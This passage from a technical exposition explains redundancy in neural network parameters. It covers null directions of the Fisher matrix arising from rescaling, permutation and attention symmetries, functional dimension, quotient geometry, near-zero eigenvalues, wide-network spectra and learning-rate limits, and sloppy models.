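We can confirm from the Jacobian that $v$ is a null direction. When the unit is on, it contributes $a(w\cdot x+b)$, which changes along $v$ at the rate $a\,(w\cdot x)+ab-a(w\cdot x+b)=0$. When it is off, every derivative of its contribution is zero. If the unit has several outgoing weights, $v$ contains the negative of each.

Every hidden unit has its own rescaling, so a ReLU network typically has at least as many null directions as hidden units. A network with the shape of the digit recogniser has 128 of these rescaling directions. The softmax output adds 65 directions that shift all ten logits equally, for a total of 193, or 0.35 per cent of the parameters.

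Transformers have a larger symmetry of the same kind. An attention head, the component that moves information between positions in a text, multiplies each position's vector by a value matrix $W_V$, takes a weighted average over positions, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$. Only the product $W_OW_V$ affects the network's output, as Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). For any invertible matrix $C$, replacing $W_V$ by $CW_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_OC^{-1}$ therefore leaves the output unchanged. This is the product model $y=abx$ with matrices in place of numbers. A head of dimension 64 has $64^2=4{,}096$ such null directions. $C$ can be any invertible matrix because no non-linearity separates $W_V$ and $W_O$, whereas with a ReLU between them it could only rescale and reorder the units.

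### Copies that add no null directions

Exchanging two hidden units in the same layer, together with all their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 64 units has $64!$ orderings, or about $10^{89}$. These orderings add no null directions, because exchanging two units with different weights cannot be done by an arbitrarily small change in the parameters.

The same holds for changes of sign in tanh networks. Since $\tanh(-t)=-\tanh t$, one can reverse the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studies networks with one input and $h$ hidden units,

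$$f(x)=d+\sum_{i=1}^{h}a_i\tanh(b_ix+c_i),$$

and builds on a theorem that Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992. A parameter vector is irreducible if no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. Sussmann showed that two irreducible parameter vectors of this architecture give the same function only if exchanges and sign reversals turn one into the other. Each such function therefore has exactly $2^h\,h!$ parameter vectors, all isolated from one another. With two hidden units there are eight.

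Every irreducible parameter vector is locally identifiable because the other parameter vectors that give the same function are isolated from it. By Rothenberg's theorem, the Fisher matrix then has full rank at regular points, as long as the inputs are varied enough. A typical tanh network of this kind therefore has no null directions when its output is a Gaussian mean, while a ReLU network of the same size typically has at least $h$.

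Reducible tanh networks do have null directions. Sussmann's conditions for reducibility cover three situations:

- An inactive unit has $a_i=0$, so $b_i$ and $c_i$ can take any values.
- A constant unit has $b_i=0$ and adds the number $a_i\tanh c_i$ to every output. The output bias $d$ can absorb any change in this number, which leaves two free dimensions among $a_i$, $c_i$ and $d$.
- Duplicate units have the same incoming weight and bias, so that only the sum $a_i+a_j$ matters. If the incoming weights and biases are equal but opposite in sign, only the difference $a_i-a_j$ matters.

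Each condition requires an exact equality, so a randomly chosen parameter vector is almost never reducible. Farrugia-Roberts argues that reducible vectors may matter anyway, because training does not choose parameters at random and may favour simple solutions.

In a reducible network, the equivalent parameter vectors are not isolated. Farrugia-Roberts proves that a path of straight segments connects any two of them without changing the function. The path first turns a redundant unit into a blank one, with all its weights zero. Another unit can then move into the blank in three steps. First, the blank's incoming weight and bias change to match the other unit's, which has no effect on the function because the blank's outgoing weight is still zero. Next, the outgoing weight shifts gradually from the old unit to the new one, keeping the sum constant. Finally, the old unit's incoming weight and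 bias go to zero. With the blank as temporary storage, a continuous path can exchange any two units or reverse the signs of one unit's parameters. If half the hidden units would be enough to compute the function, seven segments are enough to connect any two equivalent vectors.

At a duplicate pair, the Fisher matrix has more null directions than there are directions that leave the function exactly unchanged. Suppose units 1 and 2 share the weight $b$ and the bias $c$, and write $s(x)=1-\tanh^2(bx+c)$. The derivatives of the output with respect to the six parameters are $\tanh(bx+c)$ for each output weight, $a_1s$ and $a_2s$ for the biases, and $a_1xs$ and $a_2xs$ for the incoming weights. Only three of these functions are independent, so there are three null directions. Raising $a_1$ and lowering $a_2$ by the same amount never changes the function. The other two directions make the units'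 incoming weights or biases differ, for example by moving $b_1$ by $a_2\varepsilon$ and $b_2$ by $-a_1\varepsilon$. The first-order effects cancel, but the function still changes in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$ unless $a_1$, $a_2$ or their sum is zero. Such a pair is a singular point, and training slows down near it.

### Functional dimension

A list of symmetries gives only a lower bound on the number of null directions, because a particular parameter vector may have null directions that don't come from those symmetries. The rank of the Jacobian gives the exact number. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, define the batch functional dimension of $\theta$ on a finite set of inputs as the rank of the Jacobian on those inputs. This rank counts the independent ways small parameter changes can alter the outputs on those inputs.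 The functional dimension of $\theta$ is the largest such rank over all finite sets of inputs. Because a ReLU has a kink at zero, the definition includes only inputs at which the output depends smoothly on the parameters. For almost every $\theta$, almost every input meets this condition.

In regression with Gaussian noise, the number of directions that are null on every such input is $P$ minus the functional dimension. With a softmax output there may be more null directions, since the logits can change without changing the probabilities.

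Grigsby and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network that has one input, two hidden ReLUs and one output, which also passes through a ReLU:

$$f(x)=\sigma\big(a_1\,\sigma(w_1x+b_1)+a_2\,\sigma(w_2x+b_2)+g\big).$$

It has seven parameters. Let $b_2=-1$ and let the other six equal 1. The function is then 1 up to $x=-1$, $x+2$ between $-1$ and 1, and $2x+1$ beyond. Five numbers describe a function of this shape: the positions of the two bends, the two non-zero slopes and the height of the flat part. With columns in the order $w_1,b_1,a_1,w_2,b_2,a_2,g$, the row of the Jacobian for an input $x$ is

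$$\begin{array}{lrrrrrrr}
x<-1: & (0, & 0, & 0, & 0, & 0, & 0, & 1)\\
-1<x<1: & (x, & 1, & x+1, & 0, & 0, & 0, & 1)\\
x>1: & (x, & 1, & x+1, & x, & 1, & x-1, & 1).
\end{array}$$

The $a_1$ column is the $w_1$ column plus the $b_1$ column, and the $a_2$ column is the $w_2$ column minus the $b_2$ column. No other relation holds on all three pieces, so the rank is 5. The two null directions are $(1,1,-1)$ in $(w_1,b_1,a_1)$ and $(1,-1,-1)$ in $(w_2,b_2,a_2)$, which are the tangent vectors of the two rescalings.

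The functional dimension falls to 2 if $w_2=a_2=1$ and the other five parameters equal $-1$. The function is then $\sigma(x-2)$, and the position of the bend and the slope determine a function of this shape. The first hidden unit is on only when $x<-1$, where the final ReLU's input is already negative and the unit lowers it further. Small changes to the unit's three parameters therefore leave the function unchanged. The other two null directions come from rescaling the second unit and from offsetting a change in $b_2$ with a change in $g$, since both parameters shift the bend.

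Because of the rescalings, the functional dimension of a ReLU network is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Each hidden unit has one bias, so this bound equals the number of weights plus the number of output biases. It is 5 for the small network and 54,922 for a network with the shape of the digit recogniser. The bound also holds where a unit's weights are all zero and rescaling leaves the parameters unchanged, because the rank at a point cannot exceed the highest rank at nearby points.

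Dead units are one reason a network may fall short of the bound. A dead unit stays off for every input, even after small changes to the parameters, so all its incoming and outgoing weights are null. The functional dimension can then be no higher than the bound for the same network without that unit. From the second hidden layer on, a unit receives only ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so it is dead if its bias and all its incoming weights are negative. If each parameter is drawn independently from a distribution symmetric about zero, these are all negative with probability $1/2^{\,n+1}$ for a unit with $n$ inputs. This is one in eight for two inputs but less than $10^{-19}$ for 64, so random signs alone rarely produce dead units in wide layers.

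Two parameter vectors can compute the same function but have different functional dimensions. In the network $\sigma(x-2)$ above, setting the first hidden unit to $w_1=1$, $b_1=-3$, $a_1=0$ leaves the function unchanged, because the unit's outgoing weight is zero. But changing $a_1$ now adds a bend at $x=3$, so the functional dimension is now 3 instead of 2.

### Redundancy on the available data

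The batch functional dimension on a training set is usually far smaller than the full functional dimension. It is at most the number of outputs times the number of samples, by the rank bound given earlier. With 10 outputs and 1,000 samples, the bound is 10,000, so a network with a million parameters has at least 990,000 null directions on those data, whatever its weights.

Adding samples does not always raise the rank. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear in the input within each one. Grigsby and colleagues show that, for most parameter vectors, once a region contains $n_0+1$ well-placed samples, where $n_0$ is the number of inputs, further samples from that region do not raise the rank. In the one-input network above, for example, a third sample on the same piece does not raise the rank beyond what the first two give. For images of 784 pixels, 785 well-placed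 samples per region are enough.

The same limit applies to training steps. The gradient of the loss is $J^\top$ multiplied by the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, so it is a linear combination of the rows of $J$. A gradient step on 1,000 samples with ten outputs each therefore stays within a subspace of at most 10,000 dimensions. That subspace changes as the parameters change, so a long training run can move the parameters in more than 10,000 dimensions.

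The duplicate tanh units raise the question of whether a null direction on a data set is an exact freedom or only a first-order one. Grigsby and Lindsey (2024), in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, prove that it is typically exact in ReLU networks with one output. If $r$ is the batch functional dimension, then near almost every parameter vector one can choose coordinates so that $r$ of them determine the outputs on the data and the other $P-r$ have no effect. The null directions are then tangent to a surface on which these outputs are constant. They therefore describe the batch functional dimension as the local number of effective trainable parameters.

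Moving along such a surface can still change the outputs on new inputs. In the small network at the setting with functional dimension 5, both hidden units are off at $x=-3$ and $x=-2$, so the output at these inputs is $g$. If the data consist of these two inputs, six of the seven dimensions are null. Doubling $a_1$ raises $f(0)$ from 2 to 3 but leaves both outputs at 1, so the data do not determine $a_1$.

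### How a layer becomes redundant on a data set

Counting the rows of the Jacobian does not show which weights are redundant. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three structures inside a network that produce null directions on a data set. Two of them follow from the chain rule. Let $h_j(x)$ be the activation of unit $j$ in one layer, and let $p_i(x)=\sum_jW_{ij}h_j(x)$ be the weighted sum entering unit $i$ in the next. (The bias counts as the weight of an extra activation that always equals 1.) The derivative of output $k$ with respect to a weight is

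$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial p_i}\,h_j(x),$$

the product of a gradient passed back from the output and an activation passed forward from the input. A linear dependence in either factor makes some combinations of weights redundant.

A layer's activations are linearly dependent on the data if $\sum_jc_jh_j(x)=0$ for every input in the data, for some nonzero vector $c$. Adding any multiple of $c$ to the weights that enter a unit in the next layer then leaves its weighted sum unchanged. A single relation therefore gives one null direction for each unit in the next layer, and moving the weights any distance along these directions leaves the outputs on the data unchanged. The simplest example is a pixel that is black in every training image, because the weights leaving it are always multiplied by zero. If 50 pixels are always black, a first hidden layer of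 64 units has 3,200 null directions from these pixels, compared with 128 rescalings in the whole network. The weights leaving one of these pixels would affect the output on a new image in which that pixel is white. Bushnaq and colleagues note that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes such weights towards zero during training.

The gradients are dependent if $\sum_ir_i\,\partial f_k/\partial p_i=0$ for every input and every output $k$. Changing the weight from a unit $j$ in the preceding layer into each unit $i$ by $\varepsilon r_i$ then leaves the output unchanged to first order. One such relation gives a null direction for each unit in the preceding layer and one for the bias. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that higher-order terms may still change the function. They do for the duplicate tanh pair, whose gradients are $a_1s$ and $a_2s$. Here $r=(a_2,-a_1)$, and the resulting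 null directions are the two along which the function changes in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$.

ReLUs that switch on for exactly the same training inputs are also redundant, because they act as a linear layer on those inputs and their parameters can be mixed in some ways without changing the outputs there. An example is the network $a_1\sigma(w_1x+b_1)+a_2\sigma(w_2x+b_2)$ with $a_1=a_2=w_1=w_2=1$, $b_1=1$ and $b_2=-1$, and data $x=-3,-2,2,3$. Both units are off for the two negative inputs and on for the two positive ones, and the outputs are 0, 0, 4 and 6. Adding a tenth of the second unit's incoming parameters to those of the first gives $w_1=1.1$ and $b_1=0.9$. If $a_2$ is lowered to 0.9 to compensate, the outputs on the data are still 0, 0, 4 and 6. But at $x=0$, where only the first unit is on, the output falls from 1 to 0.9.

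A block of $s$ synchronised units generally has $s^2$ null directions, one for each entry of an $s\times s$ mixing matrix. Of these, $s$ are ordinary rescalings and the other $s(s-1)$ are new. In the example, the Jacobian on the four inputs has rank 2, which leaves $2^2=4$ null directions among six parameters. The count is lower if the weighted sums entering the block are linearly dependent, because some of these directions then coincide with null directions already counted. Attention heads that attend to the same positions on all the data can mix in the same way.

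Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim that these three structures explain all the degeneracy in a network, and they do not expect exact dependence or synchronisation to be common in real networks. Exact cases occur, as with the black pixels, and are unavoidable when a layer has more units than there are samples. More often a relation holds only approximately and produces a small eigenvalue instead of a zero eigenvalue.

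### Dividing out the symmetries

When a null direction comes from a symmetry, one can remove it by treating the whole orbit as a single point. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, do this for networks with $m$ hidden units in one layer,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),\qquad \sigma(ct)=c^p\sigma(t)\ \text{ for } c>0.$$

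The ReLU satisfies this condition with $p=1$ and the squaring function with $p=2$. Multiplying $w_i$ by $c$ and $a_i$ by $c^{-p}$ preserves the function, so each unit has the null direction $(-pa_i,\,w_i)$. An orbit consists of all parameter vectors reachable from a given one by such rescalings and by exchanging units.

The construction works on the set of parameter vectors at which the orbit has its full $m$ dimensions and every null direction is tangent to the orbit. Dong and Cheng call this the regular set. The orbits through its points form a smooth quotient space with $m$ fewer dimensions than the parameter space.

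To measure lengths in the quotient, we split a parameter step into a part along the orbit and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the orbit leaves the outputs unchanged and has length zero. The perpendicular part changes the outputs, and its length under the pulled-back metric is the length of the step between orbits. This length doesn't depend on where on the orbit the step begins, because a rescaling carries the step to any other starting point on the orbit without changing its effect on the outputs. Every non-zero step in the quotient has positive length, so the quotient metric has no null directions.

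A single squaring unit with two inputs makes this concrete. The network $f(x)=a(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)^2$ has three parameters, and the rescaling accounts for one null direction. Each orbit with $w\neq0$ contains a parameter vector whose incoming weights have length 1, so two numbers identify the orbit: the strength $s=a\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ and the angle $\varphi$ of $w$. If the two inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the output has Gaussian noise of variance 1, a small step in the quotient has squared length

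$$3\,ds^2+4s^2\,d\varphi^2.$$

The parameter vectors $(a,w_1,w_2)=(1,1,0)$ and $(\tfrac14,2,0)$ both have $s=1$ and $\varphi=0$ and compute the function $x_1^2$. Their Fisher matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&6&0\\6&12&0\\0&0&4\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}48&12&0\\12&3&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 15, 4 and 0 at the first and 51, 1 and 0 at the second. The quotient metric is the same for both.

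The quotient is not smooth where the unit is inactive, that is, where $a=0$ or $w=0$ and the network computes the zero function. The network's function is $x^\top Qx$ with $Q=a\,ww^\top$, and the matrices of this form satisfy $Q_{11}Q_{22}=Q_{12}^2$. This equation describes two cones, one for positive $a$ and one for negative $a$. Their tips meet at the zero function, so the set of functions is not a smooth surface there. As $s$ approaches zero, changing the angle $\varphi$ changes the function less and less, and at $s=0$ all angles give the same function. Dong and Cheng list coinciding units as another case where the quotient is not smooth. For activation functions such as ReLU, they show that the parameter space still divides into finitely many smooth pieces on which the rank is constant.

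The loss is constant along an orbit, so its gradient is perpendicular to the orbit, and gradient descent with very small steps never moves along it. But how fast the function changes depends on where the parameters are in the orbit. In the product model, $ab$ changes at a rate proportional to $a^2+b^2$, which is 80 times greater at $(20,\,0.1)$ than at the equivalent point $(2,1)$. Steepest descent under the quotient metric would change the function at the same speed from either point.

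Dong and Cheng tested these ideas on networks of several squaring units, for which $Q=\sum_ia_iw_iw_i^\top$. They trained a network to nearly zero error, then made equivalent copies by exchanging and rescaling units. The Hessian of the loss with respect to the parameters had different eigenvalues in different copies, while the Hessian with respect to the entries of $Q$ was the same in all of them. In a second experiment, they measured how quickly gradient descent reduced the loss over a short run. The overall size of the curvature in $Q$ predicted this speed more reliably than the condition number in parameter space, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of dividing out symmetries, because the condition number measures how uneven the curvature is rather than how large.

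Networks of several squaring units also have a symmetry that the orbits in this construction leave out. If $a_1=a_2=1$, $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(0,1)$, the function is $x_1^2+x_2^2$, and rotating both weight vectors by the same angle does not change it. This rotation is neither a rescaling nor an exchange. The network has six parameters and $Q$ has three independent entries, so there are at least three null directions, but only two rescalings. A similar count shows that with two or more squaring units, no parameter vector meets the conditions for the regular set. Describing the function by $Q$ avoids the problem, because the rotations also leave $Q$ unchanged. For architectures without such a formula, one can compare the rank of the Jacobian with the number of known symmetries to check whether any null directions remain unexplained.

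Limited data cause a similar problem. Dong and Cheng define their metric on a finite sample, and the network has one output, so the Jacobian's rank is at most the number of samples. With fewer than $P-m$ samples, some null directions are not tangent to the orbit and the regular set is empty. A network with a million parameters and 1,000 hidden units would need at least 999,000 samples.

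## Near redundancy: why most Fisher eigenvalues are close to zero

Exact null directions are often only a small part of a network's redundancy. A classifier for colour photographs with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs, ten outputs and no biases has 410,880 parameters. Rescaling the hidden units gives 256 null directions and shifting all the logits equally gives another 128, together 0.09 per cent of the number of parameters. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of such photographs, has 50,000 training images, which allow a rank of up to 450,000, so a shortage of data need not add more null directions. The network's Fisher matrix could therefore have nearly full rank. Yet Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, trained this network on CIFAR-10 and traced all but about 900 of its directions to changes that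 barely affect the function it computes.

A trained network usually has a few large Fisher eigenvalues and many close to zero. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that the eigenvalues of a trained network's Gauss-Newton matrix fall rapidly and that most gradients lie along the eigenvectors of the largest ones.

### Symmetries that a ReLU only weakens

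A network with two weight matrices and no non-linearity computes $W_2W_1x$. Replacing the weights with $BW_1$ and $W_2B^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $B$, leaves this function unchanged, as in an attention head. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and three outputs, the network has 460 parameters. The matrix $B$ has 400 entries, so the Fisher matrix has 400 null directions and rank 60.

Kühn and Rosenow introduced the non-linearity gradually. Their hidden units output $z$ when $z$ is positive and $(1-\varepsilon)z$ when it is negative, so the network is linear at $\varepsilon=0$ and an ordinary ReLU network at $\varepsilon=1$. If $v$ is a null direction of the linear network, $Jv$ is zero at $\varepsilon=0$ and grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$, so the squared length of $v$, which is the average of $|Jv|^2$, grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. In the 460-parameter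 network, nearly all the eigenvalues that started at zero kept growing in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$ up to $\varepsilon=1$. Only the 20 rescalings stayed exactly null. The rank therefore jumps from 60 to 440, but only 63 eigenvalues are large, with a small gap between them and the rest.

Kühn and Rosenow compared the CIFAR-10 network with a copy that had no hidden ReLUs. Apart from equal shifts of the logits, the copy computes a linear map with $3{,}072\times9=27{,}648$ entries, so the other 383,232 parameter directions are null. Most of the 27,648 also matter little, because they change the function only along input directions in which the photographs hardly vary. Kühn and Rosenow rescaled the inputs so that the 100 most variable input directions, which account for 90 per cent of the variance, had equal variance. These 100 input directions give $100\times9=900$ important parameter directions.

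The original ReLU network matched this count. Apart from nine outliers, its 900 most curved directions were almost perpendicular to the 409,980 unimportant directions of the linear copy, and its later directions lay almost entirely in the space spanned by those unimportant ones. Only the first 5,000 eigenvectors could be computed, but they covered 95 per cent of the linear copy's 900-dimensional space of important directions, which leaves little of it for the rest. Without the rescaling of the inputs, the boundary at 900 became gradual. These results are for the Hessian of the training loss, which need not equal the Fisher matrix.

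### A wide network with random weights

An earlier calculation predicts many small eigenvalues without using symmetries. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) studies fully connected networks in the limit of large width. In the simplest case, the input and every hidden layer have width $M$, and there are $L$ layers of weights. Each weight is an independent Gaussian with variance $\sigma_w^2/M$, and each bias is a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_b^2$. This resembles a network before training. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the $C$ outputs have Gaussian noise of variance 1.

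Let $h_j(x)$ be the activation of unit $j$ in layer $l$, and $g_i(x)$ the derivative of an output with respect to the weighted sum entering unit $i$. Four quantities, which physicists call order parameters, describe each layer:

$$q_l=\frac1M\sum_j h_j(x)^2,\quad r_l=\frac1M\sum_j h_j(x)h_j(x'),\quad \tilde q_l=\sum_i g_i(x)^2,\quad \tilde r_l=\sum_i g_i(x)g_i(x').$$

The first two describe the forward pass, for one input and for a pair of different inputs. The other two do the same for the gradients in the backward pass. In a wide layer, each weighted sum is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. If $\phi$ is the activation function, $u$ a standard Gaussian variable and $s_l^2=\sigma_w^2q_{l-1}+\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the weighted sums, then

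$$q_l=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s_lu)^2\big],\qquad \tilde q_l=\sigma_w^2\,\tilde q_{l+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(s_lu)^2\big].$$

The forward quantities start from $q_0=1$ and $r_0=0$ at the input, and the backward ones start from $\tilde q_L=\tilde r_L=1$ at the output. The rules for $r_l$ and $\tilde r_l$ have the same form as those for $q_l$ and $\tilde q_l$, but average over two correlated Gaussian variables.

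By the chain rule, the derivative of an output with respect to a weight is a product $g_ih_j$, so the squared derivatives in layer $l$ add up to $M\tilde q_l\,q_{l-1}$. The eigenvalues of $F$ therefore add up to about $CMS$, where $S=\sum_l\tilde q_l\,q_{l-1}$. The network has about $(L-1)M^2$ parameters, so the average eigenvalue is proportional to $1/M$.

The largest eigenvalue is easier to find from the tangent kernel, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues. For one output and $n$ inputs, each diagonal entry of the kernel is about $MS/n$ and each off-diagonal entry about $MR/n$, where $R=\sum_l\tilde r_l\,r_{l-1}$. The vector of ones is an eigenvector of such a matrix, and its eigenvalue is the sum of a row. With $C$ outputs there are $C$ such eigenvalues. Adding up the squares of the kernel's entries gives the second moment, so that for large $M$

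$$\text{mean}\approx\frac{CS}{(L-1)M},\qquad \text{second moment}\approx\frac{C}{L-1}\Big(\frac{n-1}{n}R^2+\frac{S^2}{n}\Big),$$

$$\lambda_{\max}\approx M\Big(\frac{n-1}{n}R+\frac{S}{n}\Big).$$

As the width grows, the mean falls as $1/M$, the second moment stays constant and the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to $M$.

A ReLU network with three layers of weights, $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no biases has $S=3$ and $R\approx0.686$. With $M=1{,}000$, one output and 1,000 inputs, it has about two million parameters. The eigenvalues of $F$ have mean 0.0015 and second moment 0.24. They add up to 3,000, and the largest, 688, accounts for nearly a quarter of that total. The other 999 eigenvalues of the kernel average 2.3, and the remaining eigenvalues of $F$ are zero because the network produces only 1,000 outputs on the data.

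More inputs would raise the rank, but the eigenvalues would still sum to about 3,000. At most about 3,000 of the two million eigenvalues can therefore exceed 1, and at most about 30 can exceed 100. In general, no more than $CMS/k$ eigenvalues can be $k$ or larger. This bound grows with $M$, while the number of parameters grows with $M^2$.

The calculation assumes that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. Karakida and colleagues later reported that Greg Yang had proved this assumption unnecessary for a wide class of activation functions. The results also require the number of outputs to stay fixed as the width $M$ grows. If the number of outputs grows in proportion to $M$, the mean eigenvalue no longer shrinks, and the largest grows at least as fast as $M$ and at most as fast as $M^2$. $R$ must also be positive,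 which requires either biases or an activation function with a non-zero average, such as the ReLU. A tanh network without biases has $R=0$ and may have no outliers.

Karakida and colleagues checked the formulas on tanh, ReLU and linear networks with three layers of weights, one output and 100 inputs, drawing 100 sets of random weights for each setting. All three statistics agreed with the theory in wide networks, and the mean agreed even in narrow ones.

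### The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate

If a network fits its data perfectly under squared error, the Hessian equals $F$. Near such a minimum, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. The displacement grows if $\eta>2/\lambda$, so convergence requires $\eta<2/\lambda_{\max}$. Momentum, which adds a fraction $\mu$ of the previous step to each new one, raises the limit to $2(1+\mu)/\lambda_{\max}$.

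For the ReLU example the limit is 0.0029, or 0.0055 with $\mu=0.9$. A network of width 100 would allow a rate ten times larger. The limit also slows progress in other directions. At $\eta=0.0029$ without momentum, each step reduces the distance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.3 by 0.7 per cent, so about half of it remains after 100 steps.

Karakida and colleagues trained networks with four layers of weights and ten outputs at many widths and learning rates. On artificial data labelled by a random network, training diverged when the learning rate was above the predicted limit and mostly converged when it was below. The same formula gave good estimates of the limit for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10. The theorem doesn't guarantee this agreement, because it assumes that the weights at the minimum follow the same distribution as random initial weights.

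### Which kinds of normalisation remove the outliers

Karakida, Akaho and Amari showed in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks* (2019) that the eigenvectors of the $C$ largest eigenvalues are combinations of the average gradients $\mathbb{E}_x[\nabla f_k]$, one for each output $k$. A step along the average gradient of an output raises that output on nearly all inputs.

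Subtracting each output's average over the data cancels this common shift. In the ReLU example, this removes the eigenvalue of 688 and leaves those that average 2.3. More generally, if the number of inputs grows in proportion to the width $M$, the largest remaining eigenvalue is at most a multiple of $\sqrt M$ in theory and stayed roughly constant in experiments. But if the number of inputs is fixed, the largest eigenvalue still grows in proportion to $M$.

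Batch normalisation subtracts a unit's average over the data and divides by its standard deviation. When it is applied to the last layer, the subtraction removes the outlier eigenvalues. They remain if only the hidden layers of a ReLU network are normalised, because the last layer still receives activations with a positive average. Layer normalisation doesn't remove them either, because it subtracts an average over the units of a layer for each input separately, which leaves the averages over inputs in place.

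In training experiments on ReLU networks with 1,000 inputs, subtracting the mean outputs allowed larger learning rates, and the maximum learning rate no longer depended on the width. The analysis averages over the whole data set, whereas batch normalisation in practice averages over the small batch used for each training step.

Karakida, Akaho and Amari found in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants in deep neural networks* (2019) that softmax classifiers also have $C$ outlier eigenvalues that grow in proportion to $M$. These outliers are more spread out than in regression because the output metric weights the logits unequally. They also change during training. In a network of width 2,000 with two classes, the largest eigenvalue of $\tfrac1nJ^\top J$ hardly changed, while that of the softmax Fisher matrix fell towards zero as the predictions became confident.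 A classifier therefore has no single learning-rate limit of the form $2/\lambda_{\max}$.

The growth with width also depends on the parametrisation. Theorists studying the tangent kernel often write each weight as $\sigma_w\omega/\sqrt M$ and train $\omega$. This multiplies the weights' Fisher entries by $\sigma_w^2/M$, so the largest eigenvalue no longer grows with width. But the gap between the kernel's largest and average eigenvalues still widens as the number of inputs increases.

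### Sloppy models

The mean-field formulas give the average and extremes of the spectrum but not its shape in between. In many scientific models, the Fisher eigenvalues are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each is smaller than the one before by a similar factor. Such models are called sloppy, as are their weak directions. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) reviews examples including models of biochemical networks, insect flight and particle accelerators.

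The standard example is a sum of exponential decays, $y(t)=\sum_i e^{-\theta_it}$, in which an experimenter sees only the total and must infer the rates. With Gaussian noise and measurements at closely spaced times, the Fisher matrix is, up to a constant factor,

$$F_{ij}=\int_0^\infty t^2e^{-(\theta_i+\theta_j)t}\,dt=\frac{2}{(\theta_i+\theta_j)^3}.$$

For rates of 1, 2 and 3, the eigenvalues are 0.277, 0.0130 and 0.00030. The eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue is about $(0.08,-0.60,0.80)$. Moving along it speeds up the fastest decay and slows down the middle one, and these effects nearly cancel. No eigenvalue is zero, but even with only three parameters the largest is about 900 times the smallest.

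An evenly spread spectrum has no natural boundary between stiff and weak directions. A sloppy model can predict well even if the data leave most of its parameters undetermined. Transtrum and colleagues explain that this happens when the new predictions depend on the same stiff parameter combinations as the data.

They also warn against relying on the eigenvalues alone, because these change with the parameters' units. Instead, they measure the width of the set of all predictions the model can make, in different directions, along shortest paths within the set. These widths do not depend on the parametrisation. In sloppy models they also shrink by similar factors, so the set resembles a ribbon that is long in one direction, narrower in the next and very thin in a third. When the parameters are the logarithms of the rates, the square roots of the Fisher eigenvalues approximate the widths.

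### What the data contribute

In linear regression with noise of variance 1, the Fisher matrix is the input correlation matrix $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, because the Jacobian of $w\cdot x$ is $x$. The inputs alone therefore determine the Fisher spectrum. Real inputs often have sloppy correlations. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of this matrix are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale for CIFAR-10 pixels, for text represented by a language model and for recordings of birds.

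Deep networks inherit some of this pattern. *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?* (Yang, Mao and Chaudhari, 2022) showed that, on typical image data, the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix and of the trained network's Fisher matrix both drop sharply at first, followed by many small eigenvalues spread over an exponentially large range. The paper also proved that the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues is at most the sum of the input correlation eigenvalues times a factor that depends on the weights. A similar bound relates the Fisher eigenvalues for one layer's weights to the correlations of the activations entering that layer. These are upper bounds, so they do not force the two spectra to have the same shape.

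*The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (Mao, 2025) describes an experiment that tests the influence of the inputs. The data had 200 Gaussian inputs, with the variance of input $i$ proportional to $e^{-ci}$, and the labels came from a random network. With $c=0.001$ the inputs have nearly equal variances, and the Fisher spectrum of the trained network was almost flat after the first hundred or so eigenvalues. With $c=0.1$ the spectrum fell by about three orders of magnitude.

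The labels also affect how quickly the eigenvalues decay. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) compares three versions of a network with 7,154 parameters, each trained on 10,000 examples. The eigenvalues dropped rapidly for MNIST images with correct labels, but hardly decayed for random images or for MNIST images with random labels. The MNIST images have the same correlations whatever their labels, so input correlations alone can't explain why those two spectra differ. However, the experiment computed gradients from the training labels instead of labels drawn from the network's predictions, so its spectra may differ from those of $F$.

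Mao and colleagues attribute the low dimensionality of deep learning to the task. A sum of exponentials can make only a limited range of predictions, but a large network can fit even random labels. They compared the predictions that many networks, with between 0.6 million and 50 million weights, made on CIFAR-10 at successive stages of training. Fifty dimensions captured 98 per cent of the structure in the distances between these predictions. Linear models trained on the raw pixels followed similar paths. These results describe the predictions reached during training, not the number of weak parameter directions.

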